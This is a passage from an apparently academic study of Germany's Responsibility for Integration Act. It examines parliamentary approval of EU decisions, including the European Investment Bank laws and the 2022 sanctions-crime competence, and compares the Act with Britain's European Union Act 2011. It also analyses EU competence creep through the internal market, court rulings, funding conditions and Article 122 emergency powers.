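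A law under Article 23(1) always needs the Bundesrat's consent. A decision under section 5 or 6 needs it only in listed fields, for instance where the Länder may legislate or where a federal law on the subject would require the Bundesrat's consent. In those fields the two procedures are nearly equivalent. Elsewhere, a government with a reliable majority in the Bundestag can get approval even if the opposition controls the Bundesrat. Kiiver expected the new rules to cause the most trouble in that situation.

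### Two laws for the Union's bank

The German legislature has used section 7 twice for the European Investment Bank (EIB), a public bank that the member states own. The Council can amend the bank's statute by unanimous vote. On 14 March 2019 the Bundestag approved a change proposed on 15 October 2018. It adopted the government's bill unchanged, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Erteilung der Zustimmung nach § 7 Absatz 2* (2019).

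The next law, in 2024, concerned Article 16(5) of the bank's statute, which limits the bank's loans and guarantees in proportion to its capital. The government sent the bill to the Bundesrat on 8 November. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Erteilung der Zustimmung nach § 7 Absatz 2* (2024) shows that the Chancellery had to correct its covering letter two weeks later, because a clerical error had left out the statement that the bill transferred sovereign powers.

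Because of the mistake, the Bundesrat's deadline became 10 January 2025, since the Basic Law gives it nine weeks to comment on such a transfer. But according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Erteilung der Zustimmung nach § 7 Absatz 2* (2024), the Bundestag passed the law on 19 December and the Bundesrat consented the next day, six weeks after the government had sent the bill.

Chancellor Olaf Scholz had lost a vote of confidence on 16 December, and his remaining coalition no longer had a majority, so the law passed only because other parties supported it or at least let it through. This is evidence against the view that approval merely records what a governing majority wants. It also suggests that nobody thought the change worth fighting over. A fight was unlikely because the responsible office itself had forgotten to label the change as a transfer of sovereign powers.

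### A new area of European criminal law

The step Germany had to approve in 2022 was more politically significant. Article 83(1) TFEU lists areas of serious cross-border crime, such as terrorism and money laundering, in which the Union may set minimum rules on offences and penalties. The Council can add an area by unanimous vote with the European Parliament's consent. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission proposed adding violations of EU sanctions.

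The German government set out the reasons in its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Entwurf eines Beschlusses des Rates* (2022). The Union was running more than 40 sanctions regimes, but the member states enforced them under very different laws. Two states did not treat violations as crimes at all and could only impose fines. The Commission had also found very few prosecutions across the Union. The main dates were these:

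- 25 May 2022: the Commission proposes the decision.
- 29 June: the member states' permanent representatives confirm the draft.
- 7 July: the European Parliament consents.
- 15 July: the German government submits its bill, beginning with the Bundesrat.
- 16 September: the Bundesrat decides to raise no objections.
- 19 September: the government sends the bill to the Bundestag.
- 26 September: the Bundestag's committee on EU affairs holds a public hearing.
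- 28 November: the Council adopts the decision.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2332 on identifying the violation of Union restrictive measures* (2022) required a unanimous vote in the Council. Germany could neither vote yes nor abstain until its own law was in force. That the decision was adopted therefore implies that the German law had passed by then, unless the minister broke the Act.

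The whole process took just over six months, and almost five of them came after the European Parliament's consent. The Bundesrat alone took nine weeks over the summer, although the measure was meant to enforce wartime sanctions and no one there objected to it. It is unclear how much of the remaining time was due to the German procedure, but the dates lend some support to Baquero Cruz's worry that approval by law would slow urgent decisions.

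The bill contains two articles. The operative one allows the German representative to approve the draft in its version of 30 June 2022, or a version with corrected wording. As the court had demanded, Parliament approves a particular text rather than a general aim. If governments had changed the substance afterwards, the permission would not have covered the new text, and Germany would have needed another law. But this precision also leaves deputies little to do besides vote yes or no, since governments have finished negotiating the draft by the time deputies see it.

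#### What the experts told the Bundestag

The hearing had no other item on its agenda, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 18. Sitzung* (2022). Hoffmeister's *Die Einführung eines neuen Kriminalitätsbereichs „Verletzung von EU-Sanktionen“* explains that the Union would receive a new competence to legislate. The 2022 decision was therefore a larger step than any passerelle decision, which can change only procedures.

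Mayer (2022), in *Zustimmungsgesetz zur Erweiterung des Straftatenkatalogs in Art. 83 AEUV*, saw no legal obstacle. He called the German approval requirement unique in the Union and said it gave the Bundestag and the Bundesrat a veto in the European legislative process. In his view, they had no duty to consent even if a proposed area of crime met all the conditions in the treaty, but he advised them to use the veto cautiously.

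In Mayer's view, much suggests that the two-thirds rule of Article 23(1) does not apply to laws approving new areas of crime, and he saw no reason to apply it in this case. His opinion supports the use of ordinary laws under section 7, but it does not settle the dispute over the flexibility clause, for which Grimm expected a two-thirds majority to be required.

Calliess (2022), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Entwurf eines Beschlusses des Rates*, thought the Bundestag was meeting its responsibility for integration by examining the draft and hearing experts. This standard is fairly easy to meet. The committee held its hearing a week after the bill reached the Bundestag and almost three months after the European text was settled, so the experts could inform the deputies' vote but could hardly change the text.

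#### What parliament approved, and what came later

The government admitted in its bill that the Council decision contained no concrete details of the future criminal law. Those would come in a directive, an EU law that each member state must implement through national legislation. The Union would adopt the directive under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Germany could be outvoted. The German law of 2022 was Germany's last chance to block the new competence as a whole.

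Mayer noted, however, that the Commission had already published an outline of the directive, which deputies could consult before voting. It listed offences such as giving money to a person on a sanctions list or helping to hide that person's assets, and normally required intent or at least gross negligence. As remaining safeguards, he pointed to the emergency brake, which would allow Germany to object if the directive affected fundamental aspects of its criminal law, and to the requirement that the German legislature write the new offences into national law.

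The Commission proposed the directive in early December 2022, days after the Council created the competence for it. The Union adopted it on 24 April 2024. The German government introduced the implementing bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen* (2025), on 3 November 2025. The Bundestag passed it on 15 January 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (2026).

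So parliament did act again, but by 2026 it was no longer free to refuse, as it had been in 2022. EU law obliged it to introduce at least the minimum rules, and it could decide only how to fit them into German law and whether to go further. The 2022 bill did not provide for parliament to revisit the question in any other way. The government wrote in the bill that the content of the law allowed neither a time limit nor an evaluation. This is understandable for a law that permits a single vote, but it means that nothing in the approval obliges anyone to check later whether the new competence has worked as parliament expected.

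### The flexibility clause in Germany and Britain

Section 8 requires a German law for every measure under the flexibility clause, however small or urgent, even if it merely extends an earlier one. In 2009, Kiiver found no other member state that appeared to have gone as far. The Czech Constitutional Court had considered the Treaty of Lisbon specific enough and relied on its own power of review. The French Constitutional Council had required a constitutional amendment before ratification, but only to approve the clauses once, not each later use of them.

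The United Kingdom soon went further in some respects with its European Union Act 2011. Before a minister could support the most far-reaching steps, such as ending the veto in foreign policy, Parliament had to pass an Act and voters had to agree in a referendum. Other steps required only an Act. For some institutional changes, such as adding advocates general at the EU's Court of Justice, a motion passed by both Houses was enough.

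Germany and Britain chose different steps for the stricter form of approval. Ending the veto in foreign policy usually takes a single vote of the Bundestag under the German Act, but would have required a referendum under the British Act. The German court wanted to keep parliament answerable for each step, whereas the British Act referred the largest decisions to the electorate.

On the flexibility clause, however, the British Act was less strict than the German one. It normally required an Act of Parliament, but it allowed a motion in both Houses if the measure was urgent, and it exempted measures that only renewed or extended earlier ones. Baquero Cruz's example of the emergency loans of 2009 shows why an exception for urgent measures might be useful. The German legislature could still act quickly, as it did for the EIB in 2024, but it would have to pass a full law.

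Between 2013 and 2017 the UK Parliament passed four Acts that approved measures under the flexibility clause. The 2014 Act covered the deposit of the EU institutions' historical archives in Florence and the Europe for Citizens funding programme. The Council adopted both measures unanimously, so under section 8 each also needed a German law. Neither measure was obviously a case of the Union seizing new powers, and the one on the archives probably drew little debate in the Bundestag.

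Britain never held a referendum under the 2011 Act, and no government tried to take a step that required one while the Act was in force. The 2016 referendum on leaving the Union took place under separate legislation, and Parliament repealed the 2011 Act through the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018. It was in force too briefly to show whether the threat of a referendum would have restrained later governments.

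### Passerelle clauses and the calls to use them

The court devoted much of its argument to the passerelle clauses, but governments have hardly tested that argument. Böttner described the clauses in 2020 as being in "a state of hibernation" since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect. The European Parliament called for their use in February 2017. Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker took up the idea that September, and the Commission followed with four formal papers, on foreign policy in September 2018, on taxation in January 2019, and on energy and climate policy and on social policy in April 2019.

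The Commission based its case partly on decisions that a single government had blocked or delayed. In June 2017, objections by some member states kept the Union from making a statement in the United Nations Human Rights Council. In two other cases that year, one state held up sanctions until the others had weakened them considerably. The Commission also complained that the veto discouraged real negotiation, because a government that can stop any result has little reason to compromise.

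It proposed introducing majority voting on taxation in four stages. Majority voting would first apply to measures against tax fraud that do not directly affect national taxing rights. It would then extend to taxes that support other policies, to areas that the Union had already largely harmonised, and finally to other taxes that matter for the single market. Each stage would need its own decision under the general passerelle clause and, in Germany, its own law.

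Böttner pointed out that the steps could be even smaller, because the European Council could switch the procedure for a single piece of legislation and leave the rest of the field under unanimity. He hoped this would make cautious governments less reluctant to use the clauses. The German legislature would then give more approvals, each covering less, and a deputy could easily agree to all of them without ever voting on whether the whole field should move to majority voting.

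None of this persuaded the governments to give up their vetoes. The next Commission, under Ursula von der Leyen, instructed its members for the economy, energy and foreign policy to make full use of the clauses. The European Parliament called for this again in July 2023, and von der Leyen renewed the call for majority voting in foreign policy in September 2025. Only a proposal on which the German representative has to vote activates section 4 or 5 of the German Act, so calls like these do not, although the government's duty to inform parliament can begin earlier.

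### An action that the Bundestag has never brought

The Act also covers the subsidiarity action, a challenge before the EU's Court of Justice to laws the Union adopts under its existing powers. Section 12 implements the rule that a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force such an action. The government must then file it without delay, and the Bundestag conducts the case. If another quarter disagrees, the application must also state their view.

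Before a law is adopted, either chamber can instead send the Union a reasoned opinion that the proposal violates subsidiarity. Section 11 leaves the procedure to each chamber's own rules. Such an opinion does not affect how the German minister may vote. The government must give the Bundestag its assessment of the Union's competence before the Council's bodies start discussing the proposal, so deputies have legal advice when they begin.

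As of 18 November 2025, the Bundestag had never brought a subsidiarity action, according to *Anwendung des Instruments der Subsidiaritätsklage* (2025), another paper by its research service. Three motions for an action failed in the plenary, and in a fourth case the deputies behind a motion only reserved the right to sue. A quarter of the members could have forced an action in any of these cases, but the groups that wanted one apparently could not reach even that threshold.

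In June 2021, the sponsors of one failed motion asked the Federal Constitutional Court to find that the government and the Bundestag had violated their responsibility for integration in the matter. In their view, this responsibility extends beyond the remedies in the Act. A minority too small to start the European procedure may still try to enforce the responsibility before the Constitutional Court.

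The absence of subsidiarity actions weakens the idea that a strong legal right for a parliamentary minority is enough to produce regular opposition to the growth of EU law. It is only limited evidence, because deputies who supported an EU law would have no reason to sue over it, and others may have doubted that they could win.

### Deterrent or formality

The passerelle clauses may have gone unused because of the Act. A German government that wants to give up a veto must first defend this in the Bundestag, and often in the Bundesrat too. The other governments know this and may drop a plan long before anyone drafts a German law, which would leave few traces. Mayer's description of the two chambers as holding a veto supports this possibility.

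But the clauses are unused everywhere, not just where Germany is an obstacle, and every other government can also veto their use. Böttner attributes the reluctance to the clauses' origins, since unanimity survived in these fields because some states insisted on it, and those same states would have to agree to remove it. In foreign policy, Germany was among the countries pushing for change. In the 2003 negotiations on the treaty's predecessor, the German and French governments each proposed majority voting as the normal rule, but neither succeeded.

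Showing that the Act itself deterred a step would require a plan that the other 26 governments supported but the German government was afraid to put before its parliament. None of the cases described here fits. The German approval requirement probably makes the clauses somewhat harder to use, but nothing in the record suggests that it has been decisive.

The evidence better supports the opposite reading, that parliament routinely approves minor matters. The two EIB laws and the British examples of measures under the flexibility clause are very clear examples of this. In 2022 the government's bill listed "none" under alternatives, and the Bundesrat raised no objections. None of the steps known to have gone through section 7 ended in a refusal.

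However, some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A government will normally bring a step to parliament only when it expects to win, so we would expect a long series of approvals even if deputies took every vote seriously. The Bundestag's adoption of the 2019 bill without changes also proves little, because an approval law only allows Germany to agree to a text that already exists.

Some of the matters have been significant. The 2022 decision gave the Union a new competence in criminal law, one of the areas the court considered most sensitive. Section 2 required Germany to pass a law before the change to Article 136 TFEU could take effect. That change gave the euro rescue fund a firmer basis in the treaty. In 2021, section 3 required another law for the decision that let the Commission borrow up to €750 billion for the recovery from the pandemic. The claim that assent is routine is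 much more accurate for sections 7 and 8 than for the Act as a whole.

Kiiver's 2009 prediction was more modest than either reading, and it has held up well. He did not think approval procedures would stop a government with a stable majority. If the main parties agreed, they could rubber-stamp a step without much public notice. But a formal vote at least gives the opposition a chance to object and makes the government explain itself. At the 2022 hearing, for example, the government had to state its reasons and independent lawyers examined them, and the step went ahead.

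The Act cannot adjust the amount of scrutiny to the importance of the change, because its triggers are treaty articles. A new lending limit for the EIB has to pass both chambers as a transfer of sovereign powers. But if the Union bases a much larger programme on an existing emergency power instead of the flexibility clause, section 8 does not apply.

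## How EU powers grow without any formal step

The Responsibility for Integration Act requires a German minister to go to parliament when a proposal rests on one of the treaty articles the Act lists. But the Union can also gain influence under articles not on the list, and through court rulings, on which no minister votes. Lawyers call it competence creep when EU powers grow through interpretation and practice, without a formal transfer.

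### What counts as creep

The political scientist Mark Pollack wrote of "creeping competence" in 1994. Garben (2017), following an earlier definition by the lawyer Stephen Weatherill, uses the term for cases where the EU "somehow manages to legislate and/or otherwise act" without a specific competence. Most of the difficulty lies in explaining the "somehow", because creep falls between several things that are easier to recognise.

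The EU treaties let the Union support education but forbid it to harmonise national school laws. An amendment allowing a common European history syllabus, ratified by all member states, would be a treaty change. When the Union pays for exchanges between schools, it lawfully uses a power it already has. A regulation prescribing the syllabus today would be plainly unlawful, and the EU's Court of Justice would presumably annul it.

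With competence creep, by contrast, the Union might publish comparisons of pupils' results, make teaching qualifications valid across borders under its rules on free movement, and pay regional subsidies only to governments that had reformed their schools. Each measure could have a sound legal basis, but together they would give the Union a say over schools that no parliament had voted to give it.

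EU powers can grow without a formal step because the treaties define some competences by field, such as education or health, and others by aim. The main aim is the creation of an internal market, and almost any field contains something that affects trade or the movement of workers. *Kompetenzaneignung ohne Vertragsänderung* (Axt, 2025) quotes the German political scientist Peter Graf Kielmansegg, who therefore calls the internal market a motor for acquiring competences. A limit in the chapter on education does not automatically apply to a law about the market.

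A weakness of the concept is that opponents of an EU law can always call it creep, and supporters can always reply that it uses a broad power as the treaty intended. The German court's idea of foreseeability helps a little. If a member of parliament who read the treaty carefully before approving it could have expected this kind of measure, the Union is probably just using the power she gave it. If the measure would have astonished her, there is a case for calling it creep, even if a court finds it lawful.

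### Health policy by way of the market

In the best-known case, the Union adopted a directive in 1998 that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty did not allow the Union to harmonise national laws to protect health, so the legislature relied on its power to harmonise laws for the internal market, now Article 114 TFEU. The Council can use that power by qualified majority, so the directive passed even though Germany voted against it. Germany then challenged the directive in court.

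In October 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the directive. The judges held that the treaty gave the Union no general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely improve the conditions for trade between states or remove appreciable distortions of competition, and differences between national laws alone are not enough. Banning tobacco advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols did not help cross-border trade. But the court added that once a measure meets this test, public health may be a decisive factor in its content.

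The legislature tried again in 2003 with a directive that banned tobacco advertising in newspapers, on the radio and online, as well as the sponsorship of cross-border events. All of these have a plausible connection to trade. The directive did not cover local posters or cinema advertisements. Germany sued again and lost in 2006.

Weatherill writes in *Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* that the 2000 Tobacco Advertising judgment was the first in which the court found that the legislature had exceeded its power to harmonise. Almost everyone who later tried to have such a measure annulled failed. He describes a circular pattern in which the court issues a formula for valid harmonisation and the legislature copies the formula's vague wording into its next law. A well-drafted law will usually survive a challenge, so he calls judicial control "largely ineffective".

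That seems slightly too pessimistic about tobacco itself, since the 2003 directive was narrower than the one the court had struck down. But Weatherill is right that judging a law by its purpose gives drafters an incentive to word the preamble to pass the test, and drafters in Brussels know the case law well enough to do so.

Garben nevertheless considers this kind of indirect legislation the least worrying form of creep, and finds soft law, policy coordination and the removal of national rules by courts far more problematic. A good reason to agree with her is that a directive has a published text, ministers and the European Parliament vote on it, and an outvoted government can sue, as Germany did twice. The other routes lack at least one of these safeguards.

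### Powers that courts find in the treaties

In 1971 the Court of Justice decided a dispute between the Commission and the Council over an international agreement on the working hours of lorry crews. The EEC Treaty did not expressly allow the Community to conclude transport agreements. The judges held that the Community could do so because it had already adopted internal rules on the same subject, and that member states could no longer make commitments that might affect those rules.

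Lawyers call these implied powers: powers that the treaty does not state but that follow from those it does. The doctrine is sensible, since common rules would be worth little if each state could undermine them in a separate agreement with a non-member. But it also means that the Union's external powers can grow as its internal law grows. Whenever the Council adopts common rules on a new subject, the states may lose their freedom to negotiate with non-members on that subject, and a deputy who reads only the treaty text will not notice.

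A court can also change a field in which the Union has no legislative power. *Where does competence creep come from?*, a summary of Garben's work in the online magazine Le Taurillon, gives the example of the 1995 Bosman ruling. The treaties then gave the Union no competence for sport. Jean-Marc Bosman, a Belgian footballer, relied on the free movement of workers, and the court ruled that clubs could not demand a fee for an out-of-contract player from another member state. It also struck down quotas on players from other member states. Professional football had to reorganise its labour market, although no legislature had taken up the subject.

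Prechal (2010), in *Competence Creep and General Principles of Law*, describes a subtler way EU powers can grow. The Court of Justice applies general principles of law to national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law, and it can derive duties to act from those principles. The principles can also affect national court procedure, which the member states otherwise organise themselves. The court can review more national decisions if it interprets the scope of EU law more broadly.

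German law can hardly require parliamentary approval when EU powers grow without a formal step. The approval requirement works by controlling how a minister votes, and nobody in the German government votes on judgments of the EU Court of Justice. If parliament dislikes an interpretation of the treaty, it can urge the government to seek an amendment, which every other member state would have to ratify.

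### Recommendations backed by money

Economic policy belongs to the member states under the treaties. They must coordinate it, and the Council may make recommendations to them, but these are not binding. Since 2010 the Union has organised this coordination in an annual cycle called the European Semester. The Commission examines each country's budget plans before the national parliament adopts the budget, and assesses the country's economic and social policies.

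A government can ignore such a recommendation, and many have. Axt describes how this changes once money depends on following it. The Union also shares competence with the states for cohesion policy, which supports economically weak regions. The structural funds made up 19.6% of the Community budget in 1988 and make up 30.5% of the budget for 2021 to 2027. If the Union pays these funds only to governments that carry out the reforms it recommends, a government that ignores a non-binding opinion on pensions or labour law loses the money.

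The Recovery and Resilience Facility, the core of the Union's response to the pandemic, already works this way. It offered €312.5 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans, at 2018 prices. To get its share, a government writes a national plan and agrees on milestones with the Union. Before each payment, the Commission checks whether the government has met them. At least 37% of a plan must serve climate objectives and at least 20% digital ones.

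In February 2025 the Commission proposed the same principle for the 2028 to 2034 budget, with a plan of reforms and investments for each country. Axt concludes that cohesion policy is turning into an informal economic policy, through which the Union takes for itself powers that the treaties leave to its members. He traces this back to 2004, when the Commission proposed supporting all regions from 2007 onwards, not mainly the poorest ones. This wider coverage matters because a policy can steer every national economy only if it reaches every region.

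The Commission's linking of advice to regional development funding is perhaps the clearest case of powers growing by combination. The Union may lawfully provide both, and linking them changed neither competence. But a finance minister who needs the money is in a different position from one who only receives advice.

The argument has limits. Governments write their own plans and can turn the money down. A country that gets little from the funds, such as Germany, has far less reason to comply than one whose public investment depends on them. The conditions are also fairly well justified, because taxpayers in one country can reasonably ask how another spends their money. But a German deputy who thinks about creep mainly in terms of German vetoes may miss this route, since it affects other countries' parliaments first.

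### New policies under the flexibility clause

Before 2009, the flexibility clause, now Article 352 TFEU, let EU powers grow without ratification. Schäfer (2013), in *Die Flexibilitätsklausel im europäischen Integrationsprozess*, traces its use from 1958 to 2012 and calls it a "door opener" to new fields.

The Community used the clause sparingly until 1972. That October the heads of state or government met in Paris, declared that they wanted common policies in several new areas, and encouraged the institutions to use the clause to create them. Over the next fifteen years the Council used it to pass laws on the environment, research, energy, development aid, regional policy and consumer protection, subjects that had no chapters of their own in the treaty.

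The treaty chapters came later. The Single European Act, the treaty revision of 1987, added environmental policy, research and regional policy. The Treaty of Maastricht added development aid and consumer protection, and the Treaty of Lisbon added energy. Schäfer treats the use of the clause as a preliminary stage in which governments tried out a policy before giving it an explicit basis.

National parliaments did vote on those treaties, but by then the policies already existed, with officials, budgets and beneficiaries. A deputy who opposed a European environmental policy in 1986 would have had to argue for dismantling one. The German court requires a law before each use of the clause, so that parliament decides before the policy exists.

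The Union has rarely used the clause since the Treaty of Lisbon. One possible reason is the German law, and Schäfer notes that the new parliamentary hurdles raise doubts about how usable the clause still is. Another possible reason is that fifty years of use had left fewer gaps to fill. When the Union needed to act quickly and on a large scale in 2020, it used a different article.

### Emergency powers under Article 122

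Article 122(1) TFEU lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation", for example when energy or other goods run seriously short. Under Article 122(2), it may grant financial assistance to a member state in difficulties caused by natural disasters or exceptional occurrences beyond its control. Mańko (2025), in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, traces both provisions back to the 1957 Treaty of Rome.

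The Commission proposes a measure, and the Council adopts it by qualified majority. The European Parliament has no vote, and the Council's president has to inform it about financial assistance only after the decision. The original clause required unanimity for the basic decision until the member states removed that requirement by treaty.

Since 2020 the Council has used the article for measures of a size and variety that its earlier history hardly suggested:

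- April 2020: emergency support for health systems in the pandemic.
- May 2020: the SURE programme, with loans of up to €100 billion to help states pay for short-time work.
- December 2020: the recovery instrument behind the €750 billion package, known as Next Generation EU.
- August 2022: coordinated cuts in gas consumption.
- October 2022: a cap on the revenues of some electricity producers and a levy on the surplus profits of fossil fuel companies, followed by a permanent framework for medical supplies in health emergencies.
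- December 2022: joint gas purchasing, faster permits for renewable energy and a mechanism to limit gas prices.
- May 2025: the SAFE programme, with loans of up to €150 billion for defence procurement.
- December 2025: a ban on returning about €210 billion of immobilised Russian central bank assets.

The levy on fossil fuel companies worked much like a tax. EU tax measures normally require unanimity, and the governments have refused to give up that veto through the general passerelle clause. But the Council adopted the levy by qualified majority, because it treated it as a temporary response to an energy crisis.

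The Russian assets were first immobilised under EU sanctions that the governments had to renew unanimously every six months, so a single government could have released them. The Council then moved the ban on returning them to Article 122, on the ground that their return would do serious economic damage, and adopted it against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia. The other sanctions still need unanimity, but for this decision a majority vote replaced the national veto, as it would under a passerelle clause. If the governments had used the passerelle clause on foreign policy, the German minister would have needed a decision by the Bundestag first.

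#### How far the article reaches

Lawyers disagree about the limits of Article 122. In its 2020 opinion on the recovery package, the Council's Legal Service argued that an "emergency rationale" applies to the whole article, so measures must be temporary and the Council may not use them to regulate a matter permanently or to replace the ordinary financing of EU policies. A 1973 Court of Justice judgment supports this view, because it held that the predecessor clause could serve only as a temporary basis.

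Mańko quotes at length from a 2023 study for the European Parliament by the lawyer Merijn Chamon, who urges caution about this reading. The first paragraph does not mention a crisis, and the Council has already used it for two permanent frameworks, one on emergency support from 2016 and the one on medical supplies from 2022. Their defenders reply that only the framework is permanent, while the powers in it apply for a limited time once the Council activates them. That distinction is fair, but it also means that the Council can create emergency powers in advance and activate them later.

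Päivi Leino-Sandberg and Matthias Ruffert think the Council stretched the article too far when it created the recovery package. Chamon calls the recent measures a "paradigm shift" because the EU now indirectly pursues an economic policy through its responses to crises. Axt makes nearly the same complaint about the conditions attached to the money. The recovery package combined an emergency power to provide the funds with reform conditions to direct their use.

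National constitutions usually place more safeguards on emergency powers. Cinnirella (2025), in *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union*, finds that they often define the kinds of emergency, specify who may declare one, limit its duration and give parliaments and courts some control over it. Portugal's constitution sets a maximum duration, for instance, and others require regular review or parliament's approval for an extension.

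Article 122 has few such safeguards. Nobody has to declare an emergency, the text contains no time limit, and the institutions that want to act also judge whether the situation justifies it. The Council has put expiry dates into most of its crisis measures, but it extended several of the 2022 energy regulations when they were about to lapse. Temporary powers can also become permanent, as joint gas purchasing did through an ordinary EU law. That law followed the sequence the Court of Justice asked for in 1973, since it has a different legal basis and the European Parliament voted on it.

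#### The European Parliament's response

In December 2020 the Union's institutions agreed on a procedure for discussing the budgetary effects of proposals under Article 122. It lasts two months at most and gives the European Parliament no veto. In July 2023 the European Parliament called for limits on the use of the article, complaining that governments had dominated decisions during the pandemic. Under Parliament's own rules since July 2024, the Commission is asked to explain why it chose Article 122, and the legal affairs committee must check that choice.

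The SAFE programme was the first test. When the Commission proposed it in March 2025, it referred to "the current exceptional security context" but did not specify which paragraph of Article 122 it relied on. The committee concluded that the article was the wrong legal basis. The Council adopted the regulation anyway in May, and in August the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul it.

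The case concerns the balance between EU institutions. If the European Parliament wins, it would gain a vote on programmes like SAFE, which would improve their democratic legitimacy. The Bundestag would gain nothing directly, unless the judges held that only the flexibility clause could serve as the measure's legal basis.

#### Why the German Act does not apply

The German Act does not list Article 122. The article changes neither the treaties nor the voting rules, so the court did not include it among the clauses for which it required approval in 2009. This looks odd when compared with the flexibility clause.

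| | Flexibility clause (Article 352) | Article 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted measures | "The appropriate measures" to attain a treaty objective | Measures "appropriate to the economic situation"; financial assistance |
| Vote in the Council | Unanimity | Qualified majority |
| European Parliament | Must consent | No vote |
| National parliaments' subsidiarity check | Yes | No |
| German approval | Law in force before the vote | None |

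The subsidiarity check does not apply to measures under Article 122, because the treaties reserve it for legislative acts. These measures may have huge effects, but they are formally executive acts, since the article prescribes no legislative procedure.

The wording of Article 122 is narrower in one respect, because it covers only measures that are economic in nature or, on a generous reading, have significant economic consequences. Still, a deputy who approved the Treaty of Lisbon in 2008 probably could not have foreseen loans for weapons or a permanent hold on a foreign state's reserves. The court thought that unforeseeable measures under the flexibility clause needed a new law even though Germany could veto them, and Germany has no veto under Article 122.

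The German parliament voted on the borrowing for the recovery package only because the Union had to change the rules on its own revenue to finance it. SAFE is smaller and fits within guarantees the EU budget already provides, so it needed no new decision on revenue and no German law. By 2025 the Union could therefore borrow for a purpose as sensitive as defence without the German parliamentary approval it had needed five years earlier.

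The other routes fall outside the Act for similar reasons. Internal market laws follow the ordinary legislative procedure, for which the Act does not require parliamentary approval. Recommendations and most spending conditions also rest on existing powers.

### Why small steps add up

EU powers can grow in this way without anyone planning to deprive parliaments of power, because people judge each step against the one before it. When lawyers in the Council assess a new proposal, they ask whether it resembles something the Council has already done, and the precedents keep growing. In 2010 the Council used Article 122 to lend to states that had lost access to affordable credit. A decade later it used the article for unemployment support and then for a general recovery programme, and in 2025 for defence. The defence measure looked quite modest next to the recovery programme, though it would have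 looked extraordinary next to the 2010 loans.

Suppose a parliament insists on a debate whenever a proposal would move at least a tenth of the decisions in some field to the Union. Twenty proposals that each move 2% will pass without debate, together moving 40% of the decisions. The parliament applied its rule correctly every time, but it measured only the size of each step when it should also have measured the total moved since the start.

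An expansion of powers can also bring its benefits before its drawbacks. In spring 2020 the benefit of SURE was obvious, because governments needed money to keep people in work. The risk was that a future Council might cite the programme as a precedent for something else. A finance minister who voted no for that reason would have had to explain to workers on short time why a legal point about Article 122 mattered more than their wages. No particular group lobbies against a precedent, because it does no immediate harm to any of them.

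Governments may welcome the loss of parliamentary control. Garben attributes creep partly to "two-level games", in which national governments use negotiations at one level to get their way at the other. A minister who cannot get a reform through the national parliament may agree to it in Brussels and return with an obligation that parliament has to implement. From outside, this looks like the Union taking power from the state, although the state's own government wanted the transfer.

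Expanded powers are also hard to take back. The Council generally has to repeal a measure by the same procedure it used to adopt it. The flexibility clause requires unanimity, so any government can veto a measure's repeal as well as its adoption. Under qualified majority voting, four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population can keep a measure in force against the other 23. The Commission also has to propose the repeal, and it may not want to. If the Court of Justice has based a ruling directly on the treaty, only a treaty amendment can reverse it.

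Expiry dates change this, because supporters need a new majority to extend a measure. The mechanism to limit gas prices lapsed in January 2025 after one extension. So accumulation is not inevitable, but without an expiry date the rules favour keeping whatever the Union has already done.

### What the sceptics get right

Much of the growth took place in the open, although the word "creep" suggests something furtive. The heads of state or government announced in Paris in 1972 that they wanted new common policies, and the Council then unanimously adopted the measures under the flexibility clause. Schäfer's central claim about the clause is that these leaders, acting together, gave the main impetus for entering new fields. The Council has also long used emergency economic powers. By 2010 it had adopted 137 acts under the original 1957 clause from which Article 122 developed, in fields as ordinary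 as agriculture and fisheries.

These facts refute the idea that a Brussels bureaucracy expands against the will of the member states. They count less against the German court's concern, which was always that governments would agree too easily and parliaments would find out too late. When the Council is unanimous, 27 ministers have consented, but the court held in 2009 that a minister's consent cannot replace parliament's.

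Between 2012 and 2014 the British government reviewed the balance of competences between the Union and the United Kingdom, field by field, and published 32 reports based on evidence from businesses, public bodies and other interested groups. The government was under pressure from its own Eurosceptic deputies, so it had good reason to find powers that the Union had wrongly acquired. The reports contained many complaints about particular laws but no general case for taking powers back.

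This counts against the stronger versions of the creep thesis. If the Union had accumulated large powers without good reason, a review of this size should have found them. But the review mostly examined whether the present division of powers served British interests, rather than how that division came about and who had approved it. It also relied heavily on people who dealt with EU law professionally. Eighteen months after the last reports, a majority of British voters chose to leave the Union, so the experts' approval had evidently not settled the matter for everyone else.

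Courts sometimes enforce limits, as a November 2025 ruling on minimum wages shows. The treaty lets the Union set minimum standards for working conditions but excludes "pay". In 2022 the Union nevertheless adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages. Denmark, which leaves wages to employers and trade unions, asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive, with Sweden's support.

The court annulled the criteria that countries with statutory minimum wages had to use when setting and updating them, and the rule that prevented countries that adjust minimum wages automatically from lowering them. It upheld the rest because, in its view, the exclusion of pay covers only direct interference in how wages are set. Countries where collective agreements cover fewer than 80% of workers, for example, still have to draw up a plan for promoting collective bargaining.

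After this ruling, Weatherill's description of judicial control as largely ineffective looks too strong, because the court removed the provisions that came closest to setting wages. But the Union now has a directive on minimum wages under a treaty that excludes pay from its powers, and the next proposal can build on that directive.

The Court of Justice also reviews one act at a time, and a government has about two months to sue for an act's annulment. Nobody can use that procedure to ask the judges whether many lawful acts have together changed the powers the member states agreed to confer.

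## Parliament's duty to watch and object between formal steps

German constitutional law requires parliament to react even when EU powers grow without a formal step. The Bundestag and the government must watch how the Union uses its powers and oppose acts that clearly exceed them. Citizens can go to court if either fails to do so.

### From approving steps to watching continuously

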